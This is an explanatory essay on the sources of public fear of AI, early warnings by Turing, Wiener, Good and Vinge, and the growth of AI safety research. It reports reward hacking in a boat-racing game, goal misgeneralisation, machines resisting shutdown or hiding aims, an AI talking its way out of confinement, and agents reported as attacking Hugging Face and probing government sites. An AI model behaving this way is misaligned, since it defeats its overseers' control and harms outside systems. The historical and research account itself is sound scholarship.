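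Fox's poll in early March even found the opposite pattern, with very conservative voters the most concerned about AI taking control of humans, at 63 percent. Conservatives may dislike the idea of being ruled by AI more than they expect it to cause extinction, or fear may have become more closely tied to party since then. An October 2025 survey supports the idea that the tie is recent, at least for some questions. Travis M. asked Americans about 16 concerns for Clearer Thinking, which publishes studies and tools on reasoning, and found no significant link between politics and overall concern about AI. All the demographic factors together explained just 8 percent of the variation between people. Women and spiritual people tended to be slightly more concerned.

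### Expecting the end of the world

That faint link with spirituality is little evidence of how people view a religious apocalypse, since a spiritual person may have no view about the last days. Billet, White and colleagues (2026) studied such views directly in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, published in March 2026 in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. They began with six pilot studies of 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet's team suspected that it also matters who people think will cause the end and what they expect to follow it, and wrote a 25-item questionnaire covering five dimensions.

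For the main study, the team registered its hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and surveyed 1,409 Americans in mid-2025. It recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. After completing the questionnaire, each person answered questions about one of five types of global risk, assigned at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) lists examples of such action, including spending 10 percent of national income, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

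| Dimension | What it measures | How it went with responses to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | A nearer end went with seeing risks as more severe and supporting extreme action |
| Human causation | Whether people will bring it about | Stronger belief went with seeing risks as more severe |
| Divine causation | Whether God or another supernatural force will | Stronger belief went with less support for extreme action |
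| Personal control | How much influence a person feels over it | More control went with more tolerance of risk and more support for extreme action |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will be good or bad | Expecting a good end went with more tolerance of risk, but also more support for extreme action |

About a third of the sample thought the world would end in their lifetime, but not all of them meant the same thing by it. Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people have human extinction in mind, while others think of a collapse of civilisation, a transformation that may lead to utopia, or a comet that destroys the planet. Petrova reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) that evangelicals and Muslims strongly believed that a divine power would cause the end, and were more hopeful about what would follow. Nonreligious people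 expected the end to come later and to bring nothing good, but they agreed with believers that humans will play a part.

StudyFinds reports that these beliefs explained roughly 15 percent of the variation in how severe people thought a risk was, and 16 percent of the variation in how much of it they would tolerate. That is a lot for a survey of attitudes, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The links remained when the team controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

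The researchers randomly assigned people to a type of risk but could not assign beliefs, such as belief in the Antichrist, so the study cannot show that those beliefs caused the reactions. Worry about nuclear war, for example, may lead someone to conclude that the end is near. Research on the coronavirus pandemic gives another reason for caution. In six studies, *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs* consistently found that people's general beliefs about the world were associated with how threatening they found a pandemic, but experimental attempts to alter those beliefs did not change the perceived threat. The interventions may have been too brief to change such basic beliefs, or the beliefs may not have been the cause.

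The study also provides limited evidence about reactions to AI. Because participants were split among five types of risk, only about 280 could have answered about technology, and that category combined AI with disinformation. The main findings describe reactions to global risks in general, so applying them to a superintelligence is an inference.

Even so, they complicate the idea that religious belief in an apocalypse makes people afraid of AI. People who expect the end soon tend to take risks more seriously, while people who leave the end to God tend to be less willing to try to prevent it, and evangelicals tend to hold both beliefs. For example, the Baptist pastor Joseph Hutchinson expects AI to play a part in the events of Revelation but does not want America to slow down. Research on climate change has found a similar complication. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and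 macro-manifestations of religiosity* calls the evidence on end-times belief and climate attitudes mixed, and describes young evangelicals who saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal.

### Stories, headlines and experience

Researchers on fiction face the same difficulty, since viewers choose their own films. In their 2018 experiment on killer robots, Young and Carpenter randomised only whether respondents were reminded of films, and the reminder made no difference overall. The stronger opposition among keen viewers of science fiction is therefore only a correlation. The experiment also appeared four years before ChatGPT's release, when hardly any respondents could have talked to a capable AI system.

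For *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a representative sample of about a thousand British adults. Cave and Dihal had earlier sorted about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines into four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope to be free of work but fear becoming useless. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then no longer need one another. They hope for power over their enemies but fear that the machines will rise up. Respondents said how concerned and how excited each of these eight ideas made them.

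Only two of the eight ideas, an easier life and a longer one, excited people more than they worried them. The other two of the four hopes caused more concern than excitement, which supports the suspicion that optimists such as Moravec can frighten readers without intending to. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots, a confusion that could well have come from films. But the survey did not compare people who knew many of the stories with people who knew few, so it shows how the British reacted to ideas found in fiction and does not show whether fiction taught them to react that way.

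University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 59.4 percent of Americans at least somewhat agree that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". This resembles the moral of the *Frankenstein* plays, such as Peake's in 1823, but the result doesn't show where people got the idea. It could have come from a film, from church or from their own unease. In the same survey, 65.9 percent agreed that AI will let humanity push beyond its current limits.

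News is easier to study than a lifetime of stories, because researchers can count articles and randomly assign people to read them. For a 2016 study, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz paid workers to label paragraphs about AI from thirty years of the *New York Times* by theme and by how hopeful they were. Coverage grew sharply from 2009 and remained more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, but worry about losing control of AI became more common in the later years. This fits the later count of articles about the apocalypse, in which AI barely featured until after 2015. Journalists were apparently writing about loss of control somewhat before they described it as the end of the world, though neither study measured what readers felt.

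In three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned people to read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits. People who read the catastrophe headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, and because assignment was random, the headlines must have caused the difference. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased systems. They found that it did not, and participants remained much more worried about the present harms.

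The result makes it more plausible that the warnings of September 2026 raised fear at least briefly. It doesn't show how much, because reading a few headlines in a survey is different from living through weeks of coverage, and a reaction recorded within minutes may fade within days. It also doesn't show whether the headlines worked by giving people new information or by reminding them of old stories. An experiment could test this by comparing reactions to a dry description of a possible accident with reactions to one that mentions Skynet.

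Direct experience of AI is another possible cause, and its link with fear seems to have reversed. In the spring of 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. By 2026, the Chapman survey found that heavy users worried less than others, and Annenberg found them much less likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on the country. These surveys asked different questions, which may explain part of the reversal. The users also changed. In early 2023 many were enthusiasts who followed the subject and had read the warnings, but three years later they included office workers who use AI to edit emails. Marketplace's reporter could not tell from the data whether familiarity calms people or calm people are readier to use AI.

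### Where the causal evidence stops

Of all these studies, only the headline experiments randomly exposed people to a possible cause and then measured their fear of an AI catastrophe. They tested news, which is not one of the five older sources. Research on religious apocalypse found a correlation with reactions to global risks in general. Research on fiction found a correlation with opinions about weapons, and reminding people of fiction changed little. Surveys show that people fear nuclear war and climate change, but not that either fear spread to AI. A survey on the influence of Malthus would first need enough respondents who know his argument.

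The claim that a lifetime of old stories prepared the public to fear AI is the hardest to test, because nearly every American adult has heard of murderous robots and there is no unexposed group for comparison. A long-running survey could partly test it by recording the same people's religious beliefs, favourite films, news habits and views on AI before and after an AI incident. If the stories make people easier to frighten, those who know them best should become more afraid than others who follow the same news and vote the same way.

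## The first scientific warnings and the stories they cited

Four scientists who warned about intelligent machines between 1951 and 1993 mentioned fiction in their warnings. The first organisation devoted to the problem did not appear until 2000. For each scientist, a reader can check whether a story supplied the argument, illustrated it, or only made it easier to say in public. Nobody kept a similar record of the stories that ordinary people absorbed before they came to fear AI.

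### Turing and *Erewhon*

Alan Turing, a mathematician who had helped break German ciphers during the war, was working on one of the first computers when he gave a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) questioned the common belief that people cannot make a machine think for them. He proposed a machine that would learn from experience while a teacher pressed two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain.

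At the end he assumed that such machines were possible and asked what would follow. Intellectuals would object because they feared for their jobs, though he thought they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. The machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

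Turing argued that machines would gain power by thinking better than people, an idea that came from his own work on what computers could do, whereas the machines in Butler's *Erewhon* can gain power without thinking at all. Turing took from the novel a familiar picture of his conclusion, but not the argument for it. Citing the novel may also have made his prediction easier to voice, since listeners could take the last line as a joke.

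Turing also warned about machines without citing Butler, in another broadcast that year that *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes. He suggested that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel humbled as a species. He compared the danger to being overtaken by pigs or rats, and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

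### Wiener and the literal-minded machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that people dismissed Butler's prediction because they believed that nothing could come out of a machine unless somebody had put it in. His counterexample was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program scored each possible move by measures such as how many pieces it would have left and how freely they could move. It then studied its past games and changed the weight it gave each measure. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat Samuel.

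Wiener's argument about learning machines can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. A learning machine works towards the measure of success that its makers give it, and ignores everything else.
2. Its makers seldom manage to put everything they care about into that measure.
3. It acts faster than people can follow, and by methods they did not foresee.
4. People can correct a process only if they learn that it is going wrong while there is still time to act.
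5. So a machine may do exactly what its makers asked, ruin what they wanted, and finish before they notice.

He wrote that people had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His main example was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Programmers would have to use war games instead, and a machine could win such a game on points while destroying the country it was defending. In a more modest example, a bottle factory run for maximum output bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

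Wiener used stories to show that an order can be carried out exactly and still go wrong. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), he drew the lesson from W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902) that if magic grants anything, "it grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". In the story, a couple use a magic charm to wish for £200. A man from the factory where their son works tells them that the machinery has killed him, and offers them £200 in sympathy. They wish their son back, hear a knock at the door, and use their last wish to send his ghost away.

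The points about speed and late discovery came from engineering and medicine. Wiener compared the owner of a very fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Wiener already had this argument when he turned to Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", since he had to alter the story to fit it. He wrote that if the boy had needed to look up the stopping spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

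The source of Wiener's idea of literal-mindedness is less certain. He retold "The Monkey's Paw" in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, nine years before Samuel published an account of his learning program. The tale may have helped him reach the idea. But anyone who had written a computer program knew that computers follow instructions literally, and the bottle factory example makes the same point without magic. Wiener most likely used the stories to illustrate his argument for readers who could not follow his mathematics.

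Wiener also made a separate argument based on slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but Wiener thought complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible. He reasoned that a Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have ended up directing his master. In the same way, Butler's prediction would come closer to coming true as machines became more capable. This argument is weaker than the one about wishes, because a slave already has desires of his own, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any.

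The golem hardly figures in the argument of *God and Golem*. Wiener mostly used religious terms to name human faults. He compared using automation for private profit or nuclear war to sorcery, and to simony, the sale of church offices. He was hardest on "gadget worshipers", who admire machines because machines never talk back and would let a machine decide so that nobody could blame them. He wrote that the robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* were the kind of subordinates such people want.

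In the book, Wiener also warned of human extinction. Engineers can design a pump to fail harmlessly because they know how pumps fail. Wiener thought such "failsafe" devices were of little use against a danger that nobody had recognised, and that people might not recognise a remote danger of human extinction until it arrived. But he called overpopulation, not machines, "by far the most serious danger" of the moment.

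In February 1964, a month before Norbert Wiener died, U.S. News & World Report asked him in an interview titled *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether talk of robots taking over the earth was science fiction. He said it was, unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike". If people let machines become smarter than themselves, he said, that would be suicide, not assassination.

### Samuel's reply

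Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by the programmer's rules.

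Samuel's remark about genies answers Wiener's illustration, but Goethe's broom needs no will to do damage, since it does so by carrying out an order. Both men agreed that people supply the machine's purpose, but they disagreed about whether people can foresee what pursuing it will involve. Trouble could begin with what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions", since a machine told to win may derive a step that its programmer would have forbidden. Wiener replied in 1964 that Samuel had, in one sense, built the checkers program's skill into it, but that he should have had no difficulty beating it if he had foreseen all its habits. Wiener admitted that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could win again after some instruction.

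Samuel had a better argument, reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). He thought that teaching a machine to imitate intelligence takes more understanding than having that intelligence, so people would necessarily remain dominant. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, and guessed that building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

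Sixty years later his general rule looks wrong. The leading AI systems are networks that adjust their own connections during training, as a simple machine called the Perceptron already did when Burck described it. Engineers can build such networks without understanding in detail how they reach their answers, and they don't always know what the systems are doing. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, the kind of delay Wiener had worried about.

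Samuel never came to share Wiener's fears. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised an early article on automatic factories in which Wiener had written that the dangers of machines were only those of human stupidity in material form. But he accused Wiener of later developing "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation. He judged the fears largely unjustified, which was reasonable in 1981, when computers had done much good and caused no disaster on the scale Wiener feared. In a draft of the same comments, however, Samuel wrote that recent progress in computer chips would have made Wiener even more worried.

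### Good and the last invention

Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German ciphers. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes him writing in 1959 that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. Good added that this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He published the better-known version in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*:

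1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

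The step from better machines to an explosion is weak because repeated improvement can also level off. If each new machine adds half as much ability as the previous one did, the gains are 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never add up to more than 2. An explosion requires machines to get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee that this condition holds, although he called the explosion unquestionable.

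Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, and remarked that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He had evidently met the idea in fiction, but he didn't name a story there. His reading also shows in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), an anthology he edited, which reprints an Isaac Asimov essay from the magazine *Fantasy and Science Fiction*, but the essay is about measuring very short times and doesn't mention robots. Fiction may have suggested the explosion to Good, but his reasoning doesn't depend on it. His remark reads like an excuse for raising a subject that other scientists might think disreputable.

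People who cite the paper as a warning tend to overlook its first sentence, which states that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". In notes from 1998, quoted in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good explained that he had written this during the Cold War and now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines. The five steps are consistent with either view because they don't specify whether the machine will be docile.

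Good also advised Stanley Kubrick on computers for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), according to You On AI's *I. J. Good*. In the film, HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills all but one of the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it. It is unclear how much of HAL was Good's idea, but the film came out too late to have influenced his paper. HAL never designs a better computer, so audiences did not learn about the intelligence explosion from the film. They saw a machine resist being switched off, whereas Turing had treated switching a machine off as a simple precaution.

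### Vinge and the wall across the future

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction novelist. In March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon after. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's argument and called the event the Singularity, a term he had been using for about ten years.

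Vinge doubted that anyone could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being the prisoner of masters who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to freedom. Vinge also doubted that rules like Asimov's would help, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the more dangerous, unrestricted machines.

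Of the four men, Vinge came closest to taking part of his argument from fiction. He wrote that science fiction writers were the first to feel the Singularity's effect, because those who tried to imagine technology far ahead met "an opaque wall across the future". Novelists find it hard to write convincing characters much cleverer than themselves, which supports his claim that nobody can predict events beyond the Singularity, but it isn't evidence that the Singularity will happen. For that, he relied on Good's argument and the growing power of computer hardware.

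### Why no research followed

AI researchers knew about these fears. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation* (1962), Samuel called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man." Burck opened his 1964 article with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster, then asked leading researchers what they expected. Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he still stood by it in 1964. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. In Burck's account, neither Simon nor Minsky drew Wiener's conclusion.

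The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that people pursue many aims at once, while a computer works only towards the one it has been given. He thought this harmless in technical work but dangerous if people let computers make social or military decisions. Burck replied on behalf of business that a company which gave up its judgement to a machine would lose to smarter competitors, whereas Butler had expected competition to push people to rely more on machines.

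The lack of a dangerous machine to study is the simplest explanation for the lack of research, but it is probably incomplete. The chess champion that Simon predicted did not arrive until 1997, and meanwhile American and British funders lost patience with parts of the field and cut their support. Yet physicists in 1942 calculated whether a bomb could ignite the air three years before they had a bomb. They had a definite question, equations for answering it and a test approaching. The scientists who warned about machines offered no comparable problem. Turing went no further than a prediction, and Good hoped that the machine itself would explain how to control it. Wiener did ask for research on systems that combine people and machines, and believed it had begun, but his examples were artificial hands and translation programs with a human expert to correct them.

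Obscurity is a weaker explanation, because Wiener was famous and published in one of the world's most widely read scientific journals. It fits Turing and Good better. Turing's talk appeared in print only after his death, and You On AI says that Good's paper attracted little attention for years. Other dangers also seemed more pressing. Burck wrote that unemployment was the fear that worried commentators, and Wiener himself put overpopulation first.

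The link with fiction probably did some harm too. Burck noted that many researchers disliked even the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it provoked emotional reactions. When *U.S. News* asked Wiener what a future computer with a gene-like memory could do, he declined to answer because it "would sound too much like science fiction". He used tales of magic to explain how a machine could go wrong, but he evidently thought that sounding like a novelist would make him less credible.

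Few later writers seem to have built directly on Wiener's argument. Decades later, a LessWrong contributor quoted the war game and the apprentice in a post titled *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. The contributor was "struck by the strong overlap" with the forum's own discussions of AI risk, which suggests that those discussions had not started from Wiener.

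## How AI safety became a research field, and how its history compares

LessWrong grew up around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was founded to bring about superintelligence sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky started the institute in 2000, when he was twenty, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. He soon came to fear that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, and the institute switched from trying to speed AI up to trying to make it safe. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on existential risk, dates the founding to 2005, but that is the year the institute moved to Silicon Valley. Readers who rely on the later date will miss the institute's change of aim.

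### The transhumanists

Beard and Torres trace the transhumanist wish to escape biological limits such as ageing and death back to the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, but transhumanists became a community only in the late 1980s and 1990s, when the internet let them find one another. Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky belonged to an especially hopeful group, the singularitarians, who thought the Singularity would be good and that people should help it along. From 2006 the institute held Singularity Summits, at first with money from Peter Thiel, and a San Francisco newspaper called the first a "coming-out party" for transhumanism. In 2011 the institute's offices were still four apartments in Berkeley. It sold its name and the summit in 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

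Nick Bostrom was a transhumanist too, and Beard and Torres date the field of existential risk research to his 2002 paper. Earlier scientists had mostly studied one danger at a time and worried about the deaths it would cause. Bostrom considered all the dangers together and asked what could keep humanity from fulfilling its potential, which in his view included becoming "posthuman", with much longer lives and much greater mental abilities. He named four ways humanity could fail to do so. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never become posthuman. In a "shriek", they become posthuman, but in a form far short of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value. Readers who don't want to become posthuman may see nothing wrong with a crunch, and Beard and Torres think most people would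 find a field with such goals absurd.

In 2005 Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which established the subject at a university. The institute closed in April 2024. By its own account, the philosophy faculty had for several years stopped it from hiring or raising money.

Bostrom's reason for putting existential risk above other problems was partly arithmetic. He reasoned as a total utilitarian, who judges an act by how much it adds to all the well-being there will ever be, and who counts future people as fully as living ones. In one calculation he took an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵⁴ years of life, including the lives of minds running on computers, and allowed only a 1 percent chance that the estimate was right. Suppose that a project lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is a change of 10⁻²⁰. The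 expected gain is then:

10⁵⁴ × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² years of life

That is more than 10³⁰ lifetimes of eighty years, so a programme that saves a few million living people looks trivial by comparison. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected the premise, arguing that we have a moral duty to make existing people happy but not to create more happy people. Others object to the method. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to cause immense suffering unless you do what he asks. However little you believe him, he can name an amount of suffering large enough to make obeying him the better choice by this arithmetic. Many philosophers take this as a sign that the arithmetic is flawed.

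### Effective altruism and its money

Effective altruists try to use reason and evidence to do as much good as they can. The movement began to take shape in 2009, when the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. At first, effective altruists mostly gave money to fight malaria and other diseases of poverty. Some then argued that most people who will ever live are not yet born, so the best way to help people is to protect the future. Nick Beckstead set out this view, which its supporters call longtermism, in his doctoral thesis.

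Effective altruists compare causes by asking how important each is, how neglected, and how tractable, meaning how much difference extra work would make. AI did well on this test largely because hardly anyone was working on it, whereas nuclear weapons and climate change already had many experts and campaigners. Beard and Torres point out that people could therefore prioritize AI without believing it was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. This means some researchers entered the field for a reason other than fearing AI most.

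The new interest helped several research centres get funding. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Rees had already attracted attention with a 2003 book in which he gave civilisation about a 50 percent chance of surviving the century. Beard and Torres consider that figure scientifically almost worthless. The Future of Life Institute followed in 2014, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre at Berkeley in 2016. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to effective altruism, awarded MIRI about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

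Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became another large donor in 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article criticizes the field's narrow circle of donors.

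### From a book to experiments

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument to a large readership. He reasoned that intelligence does not determine goals, so a machine could be brilliant and still aim only to make as many paper clips as possible. He also argued that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Good behaviour in tests would prove little, because a weak machine might be hiding its aims. Bostrom could not test any of this on a superintelligence, because none existed. The claim about resources is also less secure than it looks, because it assumes a machine that plans far ahead and can never fully meet its goal, and many AI programs are not like that.

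Most academics ignored or disliked the subject. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they dismissed it as "very fringe". The Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" in an open letter. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and thousands of others signed it, and Musk gave $10 million for grants. The letter mentioned "pitfalls" but not extinction. This mild wording probably won signatures from computer scientists who would not have endorsed a warning about superintelligence.

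*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turned the worry into a list of tasks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, credit it with setting the field's early technical agenda. Its main example is a cleaning robot, which could go wrong in five ways:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room.
- Its makers reward it for seeing no mess, so it stops looking.
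- It cannot ask a person about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from very little supervision.
- It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It learned to clean in a factory, and its habits are dangerous in an office.

People can want to solve these problems without believing in superintelligence. The examples of the vase and the unseen mess resemble Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that do what people ask and not what they want, but researchers could now build such a machine and observe its behavior.

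They soon had examples. In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered its boat in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players.

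Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a different kind of failure in 2022. They trained a program to reach a coin in a game, and in training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right-hand end. Unlike the boat's designers, who had rewarded the wrong thing, Langosco's team had rewarded the right thing, but the program still learned something else. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this possibility when they argue that careful wording would not be enough.

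These experiments show that trained systems can end up with unintended goals and that their makers may not notice during training, but they don't show that a more capable system would resist correction or kill anyone. In both games, the researchers saw the fault at once and could start again.

Many of the people who study such faults work for companies that are trying to build more powerful systems. Such researchers joined DeepMind in the early 2010s, and later OpenAI and Anthropic, because companies could offer more computing power than universities. This arrangement affects what the public learns. One former employee told the publication Transformer that OpenAI's process for approving papers was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff, who mostly cared how a paper would look. Another former researcher said that it was much easier to publish claims about how good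 AI would be than about its drawbacks. If these accounts are typical, companies' published research probably understates the failures they have seen.

### Governments and pauses

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. The 2015 letter had asked for research and avoided the word "extinction". The 2023 statement asked for nothing specific, so people who disagreed about the remedy could all sign it.

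That November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test advanced systems. Both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025, when the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some of the staff came from the older network. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of safety, had worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off.

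By 2026 the failures were also happening outside games. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It paused training again in September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Between the two announcements, Amodei, who had written about a cleaning robot ten years earlier and was now the head of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down.

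### Three waves of research

Historians of the field disagree about what united it. Beard and Torres, whose account stops in 2020, divide research on existential risk into three overlapping waves. Transhumanists made up the first wave and effective altruists the second. The third consists of researchers who came from subjects such as disaster studies and environmental science and mostly reject the idea that the field should aim to maximise the value of the future.

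The waves also used different evidence. Early writers relied heavily on pure reasoning, such as the "doomsday argument", which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length. Up to about 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that you are a random sample of everyone who will ever live. If the total will be 200 billion, your chance of having your place in the order of births is 1 in 200 billion. If the total will be 100 trillion, it is 1 in 100 trillion. Your place is therefore 500 times as likely with the smaller total, so by this reasoning you should raise your estimate of the chance that humanity dies out fairly soon. The weak point is the assumption that you are a random sample, since nobody drew you from a pool that includes people who don't yet exist. Beard and Torres note that researchers in the field widely accept such arguments, while outsiders are generally sceptical.

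Effective altruists put more weight on expert surveys and on numerical estimates they could revise. Third-wave researchers look less at single causes and more at how a society fails. Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge argued in 2018 that a global catastrophe requires damage to something people depend on, a way for the damage to spread worldwide, and a failure to prevent or contain it. A regional famine meets only the first condition. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to define, to "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion and overfishing, which build up slowly through ordinary behaviour. Superintelligence as described in 2014 is a sexy risk in her sense, while gradual disempowerment is closer to an unsexy one.

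Beard and Torres also write that early exposure to speculative fiction has "undoubtedly" been a strong personal influence on many scholars in the field. They know many of those scholars, so they may well be right, but they give no examples and do not say which ideas came from fiction.

### How the community recruits and persuades

Two sharper accounts appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors believe the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish about their own industry.

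One of the two accounts is by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who, as Princeton CITP records, worked together at that university's centre for technology policy. They studied AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and identified four mechanisms that keep it going:

1. **Online community-building.** Web forums such as LessWrong introduce newcomers to the ideas, and career advisers steer them towards jobs.
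2. **Forecasting.** Members estimate when human-level AI will arrive and how likely a disaster is, which gives the work its urgency.
3. **Research papers.** These turn the community's moral concerns into technical problems.
4. **Prize competitions.** Cash prizes draw in new people and tell them which questions matter.

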